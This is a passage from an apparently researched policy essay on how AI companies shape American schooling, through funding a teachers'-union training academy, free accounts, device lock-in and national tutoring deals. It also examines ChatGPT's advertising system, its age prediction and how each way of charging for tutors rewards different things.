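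Conversations also make contextual advertising harder to distinguish from behavioural advertising. The context on Edmodo was a classroom website, but in a chat it is whatever the pupil has just typed. A company could respond to the message about the lost job with an advertisement for cheap tuition, without storing a profile or passing the message to the advertiser (OpenAI says it keeps ChatGPT conversations from advertisers). Because the company would have disclosed nothing, COPPA's new consent requirement for disclosures would not apply.

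## Free AI tools, teacher training and lessons from AI companies

AI companies also offer schools training, lessons and free accounts. An AI company can give away the product it hopes to sell, whereas a coal company may gain goodwill from a free lesson but will not sell pupils coal because of it. A teacher who has planned a year of lessons with one chatbot may be reluctant to switch when the free period ends.

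### The teachers' union academy

On 8 July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the country's second-largest teachers' union, announced a training centre in Manhattan called the National Academy for AI Instruction. *Microsoft, OpenAI Partner With AFT to Train Teachers on AI* (Klein, 2025) reported that Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had pledged $23 million over five years. Microsoft promised $12.5 million, OpenAI $10 million and Anthropic $500,000, according to The Independent's *Big Tech training teachers to prepare classrooms for AI revolution*. The AFT hoped to reach 400,000 educators in that time, about a tenth of American teachers, who together teach more than 7.2 million pupils. If it reaches that many, the companies will have spent $57.50 per teacher, or about $3.20 per pupil.

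OpenAI's *Working with 400,000 teachers to shape the future of AI in schools* (2025) sets out the fullest terms. OpenAI promised $8 million in funding and $2 million in engineering support, computing access and technical guidance. Teachers and course developers also get priority access to its future education tools, credits for building classroom tools, and help connecting AI tools to schools' own systems. The credits are useful, but once they run out, someone will have to pay for the OpenAI models that a teacher's tool uses.

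The union kept formal control of the training. Educators design and lead it, the union owns the materials, and sessions can use any company's tools. In May 2026 the AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, said the companies had "kept their promises" not to influence the curriculum (Sparks, 2026, *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans*). But the academy still has ties to the industry. The idea came from Roy Bahat, a union member who runs Bloomberg Beta, a venture capital fund that invests in machine-learning companies, and the AFT gave him a seat on the academy's board.

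Weingarten took the money partly because, as she told The Independent, "there is no one else who is helping us with this." She said the union had approached the companies. She also wanted teachers to have a "seat at the table" while the companies were designing products for schools. Lois Weiner, a retired education professor and union member, replied: "We aren't sitting at the table. We're the meal."

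*American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25*, a critic's compilation of public records, disputes that the union needed the companies' money. The AFT collected $220 million in dues in 2023–24 and had $60 million in investments. It could have covered the academy's $4.6 million a year with about 2 percent of those dues, although that would have turned that year's $3 million surplus into a small deficit. The compilation also criticizes the union for not publishing its contracts with the companies. The AFT had faced a similar dispute over money from the Gates Foundation. It took more than $7.3 million from the foundation between 2009 and 2014, then ended the partnership because members distrusted the foundation's aims.

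Other critics would object even if a union paid for its own training. *An Uncomfortable Union*, by Cherkin and Champney, argues that teachers cannot use AI ethically at all, because companies built the models on plagiarised work and a few powerful firms take the benefits.

### What the workshops taught

Natasha Singer, a New York Times reporter who has written a book on the technology industry in schools, watched some of the union's early training. The Next Web's *How Google, Microsoft and OpenAI came to shape what US children learn* summarises her account of a workshop held the day before the academy's launch. Microsoft representatives showed about 200 teachers how to use Copilot, the company's chatbot, to write emails to parents and adapt lesson plans. They also played a cheerful video from Minecraft Education, another Microsoft product.

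A later AFT workshop in San Antonio was less tied to one brand. About 50 teachers spent three hours making lesson plans with ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Copilot and two tools designed for schools. In PBS's *Schools Race to Keep Pace with AI in the Classroom* (2026), Singer described the sessions she attended in New York as useful but "very tool and machine focused." Teachers there learned about privacy and security and made songs with an AI music app, but the sessions did not cover the harder questions that she thought pupils should learn to ask about AI.

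Including several companies' tools stops the training from favouring one chatbot, but all the companies still share an interest in getting teachers to use chatbots. A workshop could treat every brand fairly and still leave out the tasks that teachers do better without AI, much as the alcohol lessons left out cancer. Singer saw only a few early sessions, and any three-hour workshop has to omit something, so her account is more a reason to check the academy's full syllabus than a basis for judging it.

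The money did not stop the union from seeking limits on AI. In May 2026 Weingarten called for elementary schools to stop using AI tools, including digital tutors, with pupils, and for a ban on companion chatbots for children under 16. Her plan also asked the federal government to develop teacher training independently of AI developers. In making that request she partly conceded the critics' point, since her own academy depends on those developers.

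The union also used its position to negotiate over pupils' data. In September 2026 Microsoft signed the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), which bars companies from selling pupils' data or using it for advertising. The union was still negotiating with OpenAI at the time. Anthropic signed in November, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (2026).

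These concessions are real but leave some large gaps. The version Microsoft signed covers only products designed mainly for education, so it leaves out general office software that schools also use. A district gets enforceable rights only if it adds the terms to its own contract. The agreement lasts two years unless both sides renew it, and a company can withdraw with 60 days' notice. Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, also noted that Microsoft may use data stripped of names to improve its products, although AI models can sometimes identify the people in such data.

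The standard's text describes it as "a seal of excellence", and Microsoft has pledged more than half of the money pledged to the academy that awards the seal. The academy can revoke the seal and say so publicly, but it would be acting against its largest funder.

### CodeAI and courses written by companies

Company-backed computing lessons began well before chatbots. In the early 2010s, executives at Google and Microsoft complained that schools were not teaching enough children to program. Code.org, a non-profit with funding from both companies, released a video in 2013 starring Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg. It then helped persuade dozens of states to pass laws promoting computer science.

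Apple and Microsoft also wrote courses for the Advanced Placement programme, which offers university-level classes in high schools. Apple's course teaches Swift, its own language for iPhone apps, and Microsoft's uses Minecraft. Singer points out that there is no Pfizer course in AP biology or Raytheon course in AP physics. (Companies in other industries do sponsor lessons, but usually as extras that a teacher can leave out, whereas these courses can supply a whole year's curriculum.)

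Pupils learned something of value from the coding campaign, but its promise of secure, well-paid jobs has not held up well. AI now writes much of the code that junior programmers used to write, and Singer said in Fresh Air's *Understanding the tech giants' oversized influence in American schools* that computer science graduates were struggling to find work. She thought the companies had gained mainly goodwill, and did not know how much the campaign had helped them with hiring. The campaign is a warning even if everyone acted in good faith, because schools built courses around the skills the companies said they wanted at the time, and those courses outlasted the demand.

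In 2026 Code.org renamed itself CodeAI. On 18 August OpenAI announced a "signature partnership" with the organisation in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the post that launched a new version of its chatbot for 13- to 17-year-olds. The partnership is meant to help teenagers understand, direct and question AI, and to give teachers "a meaningful role" in how it enters classrooms. In the post, OpenAI does not state how much it is paying, how long the partnership will last or who approves the lessons. As announced, the partnership gives teachers less protection than the AFT's deal, in which the union owns the materials.

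CodeAI's chief executive, Karim Meghji, said pupils should learn to catch AI's mistakes and to know "when to stop trusting it." Lessons that teach this using ChatGPT's own errors would be hard to dismiss as marketing. But a lesson about ChatGPT could be entirely accurate and still leave out who profits from it, so a better test is whether the lessons also cover the business. Alicia Streight, a mathematics teacher in Oakland, asks her pupils who built a technology, who profits from it and how it will affect them in ten years.

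The Computer Science Teachers Association also has a stake, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among its biggest donors. Bryan Twarek of the association told Singer that industry does not drive curriculum decisions in other disciplines, "and we probably shouldn't" let it do so in computing.

### Free accounts and the example of Chromebooks

Many free offers go to teachers first. Since July 2026 Anthropic has given verified American school teachers free access to Claude, its chatbot, with a library of teaching aids and links to curricula that match state standards. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teachers in November 2025, Education Week reported, and has let teachers in some districts use ChatGPT Edu, its version for schools and universities, free for about a year. Khan Academy, a non-profit provider of online lessons, made its Khanmigo assistant free for American teachers in 2024 with Microsoft's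 support, but continued to charge for pupils' and parents' access.

AI companies are also offering more to students. Google is giving students a free year of AI Pro, its paid subscription, and has promised American high schools free access to Gemini for Education. Microsoft is giving Copilot tools to every school district and community college in Washington, its home state.

Free accounts offered directly to teachers can bypass the district's checks, as Edmodo's did. When Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers, it pledged to align its protections with the federal law on school records. In August it clarified that teachers who uploaded pupils' work might still break that law unless their district had approved it.

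Singer thinks companies want pupils and teachers early because some will become lifelong customers. The spread of Chromebooks, cheap laptops that run Google's software, shows how this can happen without any single decision to depend on one company:

1. A district buys a Chromebook for each pupil because the laptops are cheap.
2. It pays for software to keep track of them and lock them during tests. Singer put the cost at around $12 a pupil each year, which would be $1.2 million for a district with 100,000 laptops.
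3. Teachers store their lessons, and pupils their work, in Google's applications.
4. Google adds Gemini to those applications. The district can start using it without new laptops or accounts, while a rival would have to persuade it to add a second system.

By 2025, Chromebooks made up 59 percent of the mobile devices shipped to American schools, according to Futuresource Consulting figures that Singer cites. Staff now describe their districts as "Google districts" or "Microsoft districts," and the systems a district already uses affect its later choices even if officials choose carefully. Miami-Dade, the country's third-largest district, spent months trying to provoke bad answers from several companies' chatbots before it chose Gemini for more than 100,000 high school students. Such tests can reveal an unsafe product, but if two products are equally safe, the one that already works with the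 district's systems has an advantage.

An AI tutor can add to this dependence because it may store each pupil's mistakes and the kinds of explanation she prefers. The AFT's standard tries to limit the problem by requiring companies to let districts export their data free of charge in common file formats and forbidding barriers to leaving. Districts could then keep their records, but teachers' habits and the instructions they have refined for one chatbot would not transfer, and a rival's tutor may not be able to make much use of another system's notes on a child.

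Schools can still abandon technology they are locked into, though doing so is expensive. In 2026 Los Angeles agreed to stop issuing Chromebooks and iPads to pupils from prekindergarten to first grade. By then, American schools had spent tens of billions of dollars on classroom technology in a decade, and Singer writes that laptops and learning apps had generally not improved results.

### Grok in El Salvador

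A national deal can create this dependence across a whole school system at once. In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI announced that it would develop a tutoring system for El Salvador with its Grok chatbot. Singer (2026) reported in *As Schools Embrace A.I. Tools, Skeptics Raise Concerns* that the system is for more than a million pupils in thousands of schools. xAI makes the model and is also building the tutor, so a commercial or political bias in either would reach pupils throughout the country, and teachers would have no second official tutor to compare it with. The plan is not evidence that Grok teaches well. Studies of hundreds of schools in Peru found that an earlier scheme, One Laptop per Child, did not improve pupils' cognitive skills or academic results.

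Other governments have bargained harder or started smaller. More than 90 percent of Estonia's high school pupils were already using chatbots for schoolwork when the country began its national programme. Estonia pressed American companies to adapt their products, and researchers at the University of Tartu worked with OpenAI on a version that answers pupils with questions instead of solutions. Iceland gave Gemini or Claude to several hundred teachers but no pupils, with university researchers studying how the teachers used them. Both arrangements still introduce teachers to particular companies' products, but they give the government more say, or at least some evidence, before it commits a generation of pupils to them.

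### The comparison with drug companies' seminars

Microsoft's workshop reminded Singer of the seminars that drug companies organise for doctors. Adriane Fugh-Berman, a pharmacology professor who studies the drug industry's influence on medicine, told her that "industry funds what helps industry."

Colette DeJong and colleagues measured that influence in *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries* (2016). They matched records of company payments with the prescriptions that 279,669 American doctors wrote for four heavily promoted drugs. Nearly all the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average.

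Doctors who had accepted a single meal were more likely than those who had accepted none to prescribe the promoted drug instead of its alternatives. The odds were 18 percent higher for a cholesterol drug, 52 and 70 percent higher for two blood-pressure drugs, and more than twice as high for an antidepressant. If a doctor would otherwise choose a drug for ten patients in 100, 70 percent higher odds would mean choosing it for about 16. Doctors who accepted more meals, or more expensive ones, prescribed the drugs at higher rates still. The study cannot show that the meals caused this, because companies may invite doctors who already like a drug, and those doctors may be more willing to come.

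The comparison with doctors holds in one important way, because a teacher also chooses a product for someone who trusts her judgement and has little say in the choice. Given the study's findings, it would also be unwise to dismiss $57.50 a teacher as too small to matter, although that money pays for training rather than meals.

The comparison with drug companies' free meals for doctors also fails in other ways. A meal promotes one company's drug, whereas the academy teaches with rival companies' tools. Teachers may also have less choice than doctors, because many districts decide which chatbots to allow. Perhaps the largest difference is that regulators require trials before a company can sell a new drug, but no regulator requires a company to show that an AI tutor helps pupils learn. A doctor swayed by a free lunch therefore still prescribes something that works for some condition, while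 a company selling an AI tutor has more room to mislead in its sales presentations.

American law also requires drug companies to publish what they pay doctors, and DeJong's study relied on those records. There is no equivalent national register of payments to teachers. Without one, researchers would struggle to tell whether teachers who attend company-funded training later recommend the funders' products or use more AI in general.

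### The companies' case

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, argued that companies stepped in because public schools were not equipped to teach modern subjects, but he conceded to Singer that public education should not have to depend on companies in this way. Maggie Johnson, the head of Google's charitable arm, made a similar argument and said Google had given free coding materials to millions of underserved pupils.

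Only 18 percent of American public school teachers told Gallup that administrators had given them formal guidance on using AI, although many of their pupils already use it. Teachers may wait years for an independent public course. The federal government has encouraged companies to pay for AI education, and more than 100 have signed up.

But the shortage is a better reason to accept companies' money than to give them control. Microsoft gave the National Education Association, the largest American teachers' union, $325,000 for short online courses. The terms were much like the AFT's, with educators in charge and several companies' tools in use. The union's policy director said it had been "very mindful of what a technology company stands to gain." Companies that only wanted to fill a gap could accept such terms everywhere, publish their contracts and let schools teach when not to use a chatbot.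 The argument that companies are filling a gap is weaker for a course built around one company's programming language.

### The limits in New York and Los Angeles

In September 2026 New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest American school districts, restricted students' use of generative AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Mayor Zohran Mamdani and Governor Kathy Hochul announced New York's moratorium. It lasts one year. Sparks wrote that it covers elementary, middle and most high schools, but another Education Week report that month, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, listed only elementary and middle schools. The same report said the Los Angeles moratorium applies to all students.

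The campaigners objected partly to commercial influence. Singer told Fresh Air that parents' groups in both cities felt technology companies had "runaway power in schools" and wanted schools to hold off on using AI until there was proof that it helps children learn. Lila Byock of Schools Beyond Screens told the Los Angeles school board, "Ten years ago, we bought the narrative from the tech companies." Weingarten, whose union's plan resembles both cities' policies, had complained in May of the industry's "overwhelming influence" on lawmakers. In New York, thousands of parents signed a petition for a pause, and more than half of the city council asked for a pause of several years.

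It is less clear whether the districts shared this reason. The AFT presents the New York policy as a victory for its framework on screens and AI for young children, and neither its announcement nor Sparks's report attributes the limits in either city to commercial influence. Los Angeles also had a bad experience after launching a chatbot called Ed. The start-up that built it soon proved unable to serve such a large district, and federal prosecutors later charged its founder with defrauding investors.

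A ban on pupils' use of AI does little to limit the companies' influence on teachers, who can still attend company-funded training and accept free accounts. In New York, that training could affect how the moratorium ends. Michael Mulgrew, president of the city's teachers' union, supports the moratorium and wants teachers "who are trained already in the use of AI" to review the materials before anyone considers lifting it. Many of those teachers may have trained at an academy funded by Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

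## Advertisements in ChatGPT and the rules for students

Limits on AI in schools do not cover the chatbots that students use at home. One of these, ChatGPT, has carried advertisements in the United States since 9 February 2026. Less than two years earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" and a last resort (Rumage, *Ads Are Coming to ChatGPT. What Does That Mean for Users?*, 2026). *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) links the change of mind to internal documents that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of the year.

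### From an American test to 89 countries

The test began with logged-in adults on the Free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) records that it expanded first to Canada, Australia and New Zealand and then, by August, to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. OpenAI added 31 European countries later that month, followed by India, parts of the Middle East and North Africa, and much of Southeast Asia. By 21 October, ads had expanded to 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

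OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that, at the end of August, advertising was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. More than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week, so that was at most about a dollar per user. The company aims to reach $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). That would be about $83 for each of the 1.2 billion weekly users it reported in October. OpenAI therefore has a strong reason to show more advertisements, or to show them to more people, and every exemption for students costs it some income.

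### How the system picks an advertisement

An advertisement appears below ChatGPT's answer, with a label and the advertiser's name. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, a guide for advertisers, describes most of the process:

1. The advertiser writes the advertisement and sets the most it will pay. It can add "context hints", which describe the conversations where its product might be relevant, such as revision for a chemistry exam.
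2. OpenAI's system compares the user's current conversation with the hints, the advertisement and the web page it leads to. If the user has left personalisation on, the system can also draw on past chats, stored memories and the user's reactions to earlier advertisements.
3. If several advertisements qualify, the system holds an auction that takes account of both relevance and price.
4. The advertiser pays for each view or each click, depending on the campaign.

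The guide calls this a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" but does not give the formula. In such auctions, the system usually multiplies each bid by a relevance score. If a revision app bids $3 a click with a relevance of 0.8, and a tutoring company bids $4 with a relevance of 0.5, the app wins by 2.4 to 2.0. It pays $2.50 a click, the lowest bid that would have matched its rival's score.

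A student who turns off personalisation still sees advertisements based on the current chat. Personalised advertisements were not available at first in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

OpenAI markets study conversations to advertisers, along with conversations about shopping and travel. *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) lists learning "to understand a new concept" among the goals that bring people to ChatGPT. Education is also one of the main categories of advertising OpenAI accepts, but since September the company has expressly reserved the right to refuse advertisements that conflict with its business interests or competitive position, so it could turn away a rival AI tutor.

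That month OpenAI also began testing Sponsored Agents. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* explains that a user who clicks an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the advertiser. If a tutoring company took part, a student could go in one click from ChatGPT's explanation of a topic to a conversation the company was paying for.

### What advertisers learn

According to OpenAI's user help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisers receive totals, such as the number of views and clicks, but not chats, names, email addresses or precise locations. If a user chooses to message a business through an advertisement, the business sees only those messages.

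A click reveals somewhat more, and much of the new data goes from advertisers to OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Conversion measurement*, the company adds a reference code to the address of the advertiser's page. Tracking software on that page stores the code in a cookie so that OpenAI can connect a later purchase with the click. OpenAI's *Conversions API* recommends that advertisers report all purchases and similar events, including those without a click code. Under the company's *Conversion terms*, it can use this information to build "custom audiences" for the advertiser to target.

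An advertiser can also guess what a chat was about. It could create a group of advertisements with hints about failing chemistry and put a distinctive tag in their links. Anyone who clicked those links had probably been discussing something similar, though the advertiser would sometimes guess wrong because OpenAI does not treat hints as exact matches.

OpenAI's promise to keep conversations private from advertisers also does not cover all user data. The Keyword, a news site, reported that OpenAI's US privacy policy of 30 April allowed it to share cookie and device identifiers with marketing partners. Marketing cookies were on by default for free users, who could opt out.

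### Which claims outsiders can check

OpenAI says that advertisements run on separate systems from the model and that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" its answers. By default, ChatGPT has no access to the advertisement under its reply. A student can share the advertisement with the chatbot and ask, for example, whether the course it promotes is worth buying.

| OpenAI's claim | What an outsider can check |
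|---|---|
| It labels advertisements and keeps them apart from answers | Anyone who sees one can check |
| It keeps them away from sensitive topics | Testers can hold many conversations and count the advertisements, but they cannot cover every topic |
| It does not show them to accounts identified as under 18 | Testers can open accounts with a teenager's birth date, but this does not show how many teenagers OpenAI fails to identify |
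| Advertisers do not receive chats | Advertisers can describe their reports, and anyone can inspect the links, but not OpenAI's internal systems |
| Advertisements do not influence answers | Testers can compare answers on plans with and without advertisements, which would miss a tilt common to both |

Outsiders already do some of this work. The trade publication Search Engine Journal has compared counts of advertisements in ChatGPT and Google's AI search, but warned that the two samples were not closely comparable.

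The last claim matters most for an AI tutor and is the hardest to test. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues that a label on the advertisement does not help users find out whether OpenAI has adjusted the answer above it. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) distinguishes naming a product from subtler influence, such as framing a whole category of products favourably. To detect framing, a user would need to know how the model would have answered without the commercial influence.

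None of this is evidence that OpenAI has broken its promise. Breaking it would risk losing users' trust and prompting action by regulators. But experiments have shown that sponsorship can change a chatbot's answers when an operator asks for it, so the separation depends on OpenAI's decisions, not on a technical barrier.

### Plans and conversations without advertisements

ChatGPT has no advertisements on the personal plans above Go (Plus and Pro), the Business and Enterprise plans, or the Edu plan for schools and universities. Temporary Chats, which do not use ChatGPT's memory, also have no advertisements. Free users can switch advertisements off, but they then get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation. Go subscribers can do this only by moving back to the Free plan.

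OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) also excludes advertisements from conversations on many subjects, including political campaigning, weapons, self-harm, grief and serious illness. An automated system assesses the subject and context, and an educational purpose does not automatically make a conversation eligible. A history student who asks about the Battle of the Somme may see no advertisement because the policy excludes conversations centred on armed conflict, but it has no such exclusion for a chemistry student's question about reaction rates. The exclusions cover "significant mental health distress", but ordinary nerves before an exam might not qualify.

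OpenAI has already narrowed some of the exemptions. In February, it ruled out advertisements near "sensitive or regulated topics" such as health. In April, it stopped automatically blocking them in conversations seeking medical, legal or financial advice, although it still bars them from conversations about personal health problems. Earlier in the year, its help page also excluded people who were not logged in, as VPNCentral's *OpenAI's public pages still show ChatGPT ads as a U.S. test* recorded. By May, advertisers in the United States could reach them, according to Digiday's *'Expand thoughtfully'*.

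The rule for minors could change in the same way. When OpenAI launched the test, it listed what "will always remain true": independent answers, private conversations and users' control over their experience. The list did not include the exemption for under-18s, which OpenAI described as applying "during our test."

### How OpenAI decides who is a minor

The exemption for minors covers accounts that OpenAI identifies as belonging to someone under 18. A 15-year-old who uses ChatGPT without logging in has no account to identify, so she may see advertisements. OpenAI says the advertisements it shows to logged-out users are suitable for all audiences.

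For people who log in, OpenAI uses a program to estimate whether they are under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the estimate is based on their stated age, the age of the account, the times of day when they are active and their patterns of use over time. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics of their chats. An account used to ask about school chemistry every weekday at five o'clock could belong to a pupil or a private tutor. OpenAI says it applies the teenage protections when it is unsure.

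An adult whom the program mistakes for a minor loses some features and sees no advertisements. OpenAI sends an email if it reclassifies an existing adult account as a minor's. The user can then prove her age to Persona, an outside company, with a selfie, an identity document or both. Persona deletes these within seven days and does not pass the images to OpenAI. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults resented having to hand over more personal details to correct a chatbot's mistake.

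If the program mistakes a minor for an adult, the minor may see advertisements and loses the other protections too. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* says that users who lose the protections too early can verify their age to keep them. Correcting the mistake therefore depends on the teenager, who has much less reason to request it than a wrongly restricted adult does. As a result, complaints will tend to reveal adults the program restricts by mistake, not minors it treats as adults.

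Neither of OpenAI's explanations of the program gives an error rate. The company also has a conflict of interest when it decides how certain the program must be, because it can earn advertising money only from accounts it treats as adult. Its policy of choosing the safer experience in doubtful cases works against that incentive, but outsiders cannot see how often the company applies it. Testers who invent a birth date for a new account would still struggle to imitate months of a real teenager's use.

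Europe may have had less protection for a time. Notebookcheck reported that on 18 August, a week before advertisements were due to reach 31 European countries, OpenAI's help page still described age prediction as upcoming in the European Union. If age prediction was not yet running there when the advertisements arrived, OpenAI would have had to rely mainly on the ages users gave.

### Four learners with the same chemistry question

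Suppose four learners in the United States, all logged in and using the ordinary settings, ask ChatGPT to help them balance the equation for burning propane. Chemistry homework is not a sensitive topic, and a company selling an online chemistry course has bid to advertise beside such questions.

| Learner | How OpenAI treats the account | May see the advertisement? |
|---|---|---|
| 15-year-old on a personal account | Under 18 | No |
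| 15-year-old on the Free plan, misjudged as an adult | Adult | Yes |
| 19-year-old on the Free plan | Adult | Yes |
| 19-year-old on a university's Edu plan | Exempt because of the plan | No |

OpenAI's rules should give the two 15-year-olds the same protection, but the second sees the advertisement because of an error she may not know about. If she has left personalisation on, months of earlier schoolwork may also influence which advertisement she sees. The two 19-year-olds differ only in who pays. If the university student later asks the same question from a personal free account, she can be shown advertisements too.

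The table uses "may" because advertisements do not follow every answer. The 19-year-old on the Free plan could avoid them by using a Temporary Chat or accepting the lower message limit. The program could also misclassify him as a minor and show him none.

### ChatGPT for Teens

Since August 2026, ChatGPT has placed users it identifies as 13 to 17 in a separate version called ChatGPT for Teens. Its Study Mode asks guiding questions and takes pupils through a problem in steps. If a pupil seems to want a finished assignment, a reminder directs her to Study Mode. She or her parents can also set hours when Study Mode is on by default. The version also has quizzes, interactive diagrams, reminders to take breaks and stricter limits on harmful content. It should not use romantic language or encourage emotional dependence.

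One of the clearest differences between a teenager's free account and an adult's is that the teenager's has no advertisements. OpenAI promises this on its help pages but did not mention advertising in the launch post. A parent who read only the post would not know that the exemption existed or that it depended on the same age estimate as the other protections.

Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, defended the new version by arguing that teenagers without a safe space would "go to a less safe model experience", according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens*. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology for children, cautiously welcomed it. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky supported separate versions for minors but had not yet been able to test this one. Common Sense Media had rated ChatGPT "High Risk"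 overall after OpenAI added parental controls in 2025.

Torney and Radesky asked how easily a frustrated pupil could get around the homework reminder, perhaps by logging out, and how well OpenAI detected teenagers who were logged out or had given a false age. They also found a mistake in one of OpenAI's examples, a diagram of the ideal gas law. The law links a gas's pressure, volume, temperature and quantity, but moving the diagram's sliders did not show how the four affect one another. A pupil new to the law could easily miss the error.

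Their response did not discuss advertising, but the question about logging out also applies to it. A pupil who logs out to get a quick answer loses both Study Mode and the exemption from advertisements. The better the reminder works on her account, the more reason she may have to log out.

### What Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic have said

Other companies have chosen different arrangements. The positions below come from Qiu and Mei's comparison, which describes the products as of May 2026, and Rumage's February report.

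| Company | Stated position |
|---|---|
| Google | Shows advertisements in its AI search tools, AI Overviews and AI Mode; had "no plans" for them in the Gemini app |
| Microsoft | Shows advertisements below Copilot's answers, chosen from the whole session, with an "ad voice" that explains their connection to the conversation |
| Meta | May use conversations with its AI to personalise advertisements across its platforms; has not disclosed paid placements inside the chats |
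| Anthropic | Promises no sponsored links beside conversations with Claude, no influence by advertisers on its answers and no unsolicited product placements |

A student might not notice Meta's approach, because a chemistry question could affect what she sees later on another Meta service even if the chat has no advertisements. Microsoft's "ad voice" makes the reason for an advertisement clearer, but it also makes the advertisement more like part of the conversation.

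Google's position matters particularly to schools because in August it switched on Gemini in Google Classroom, its software for managing lessons. Its statement that it has no plans for advertising is a weaker commitment than a refusal. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, said his team was thinking "very carefully" about advertising and watching how users reacted to OpenAI's ads.

Anthropic made the firmest commitment against advertisements, arguing that they would be "incompatible" with making Claude a genuinely helpful assistant. It has also used that refusal to promote itself against OpenAI. The promise is still only a company policy, and Altman's change of mind shows how quickly a company can abandon such a policy when it needs money.

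### Whether advertising pays for free access

OpenAI's main defence of advertising is that it helps people who cannot pay. Running ChatGPT is expensive, and the company says advertisements let it offer better free and low-cost plans with higher limits. For a student without a private tutor or a parent who can help with schoolwork, a few more explanations a day could far outweigh the annoyance of advertisements below them. Students can choose a free option without advertisements, but they get fewer messages and fewer tools in exchange.

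It is less clear how much the free plan depends on this money. ChatGPT had a free plan before it had advertisements. The $1 billion annual rate in August was about a twentieth of the $20 billion in recurring revenue that Rumage reported for 2025. Advertising probably pays for some extra use now, but these figures do not show that free access would end without it. If advertising grows as OpenAI hopes, the argument will become stronger, but the company will also find it harder to give up the money.

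Critics can reply that poorer students get the tutor with the conflict of interest. A student whose parents buy Plus, or whose university buys Edu, learns without advertisements, while a student who can afford only Go pays for a subscription and still sees them. Channel One's commercials were similarly most common in poorly funded schools. The objection is weaker for school pupils, because those correctly identified as minors see no advertisements, whatever their family's income. It applies mainly to adult learners, and to minors who are logged out or whose age OpenAI has misjudged.

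The severity of the inequality depends on whether the answers really are independent of the advertising. If they are, the poorer student gives some of her attention to ads and may buy a course she does not need, which could be a reasonable trade for help she would otherwise lack. If advertising does affect the answers, the students least able to pay for a second opinion will get the worse explanations.

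OpenAI could keep most of the benefit without advertising to people who are studying. It already blocks advertisements by topic, so it could use income from advertisements in chats about shopping and travel to fund free homework help for learners of any age. Its November 2026 policy does not exempt chats about studying and still lists education among the products companies may advertise.

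## Tutors whose makers are paid for use, not learning

OpenAI's advertising income grows when people use ChatGPT more. The maker of a tutor with no advertisements or sponsor can have a similar conflict of interest, because it may earn more from students' use or satisfaction than from their learning.

### What each way of charging rewards

For years, districts paid education-technology companies the same amount whether or not their products worked, according to *Should Districts Pay Vendors Based on Student Outcomes?* (Klein, 2026). *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that a licence for Khan Academy's exercises with Khanmigo, its AI tutor, costs about $15 a pupil per year. New Mexico spends about $2.7 million a year on Amira, an AI tutor that listens to children read aloud, according to *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* (Jacobson, 2026).

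A flat fee does not directly reward heavy use. Suppose a company collects $15 a pupil and pays a model's developer half a cent for each reply. A pupil who receives 200 replies in a year costs the company $1, leaving it $14. One who receives 4,000 costs it $20, a loss of $5. Use starts to matter to the company when the contract comes up for renewal and the district asks whether pupils logged in.

| How the company charges | It earns more when | What this rewards |
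|---|---|---|
| Licence per pupil | A district buys or renews for more pupils | Persuading officials, and usage reports that look good at renewal |
| Monthly subscription | A family keeps paying | Satisfaction, good homework marks and a pupil who feels she cannot manage without the tutor |
| Charge by use | Pupils send more messages or stay longer | Long and frequent sessions |
| Payment by results | Pupils reach an agreed target | Whatever the target measures |

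A company can make money from learning under any of these arrangements, since a district or parent who sees better test results may buy again. But test results arrive months later and have many causes. The company can check minutes of use and ratings in its own records the next day, so it is likely to improve those.

### How a worse tutor can look better

In this invented example, pupils can choose one of two tutors for their homework. One gives answers on request, and the other gives hints.

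| | Tutor that gives answers | Tutor that gives hints |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises a pupil brings to it each week | 12 | 4 |
| Minutes per exercise | 5 | 12 |
| Minutes per week | 60 | 48 |
| Pupil's rating out of 5 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Homework mark | 95% | 80% |
| Later test without the tutor | 55% | 65% |

A tutor that gives answers saves the pupil time on each exercise, so the pupil brings it more exercises. A company that charges by the minute earns a quarter more from this tutor than from one that gives hints. Parents who pay by subscription see excellent homework and no sign of a problem until the test. This result depends on pupils deciding how often to open the program. In a lesson of fixed length, pupils may well spend longer with the tutor that gives hints.

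### The experiment in a Turkish high school

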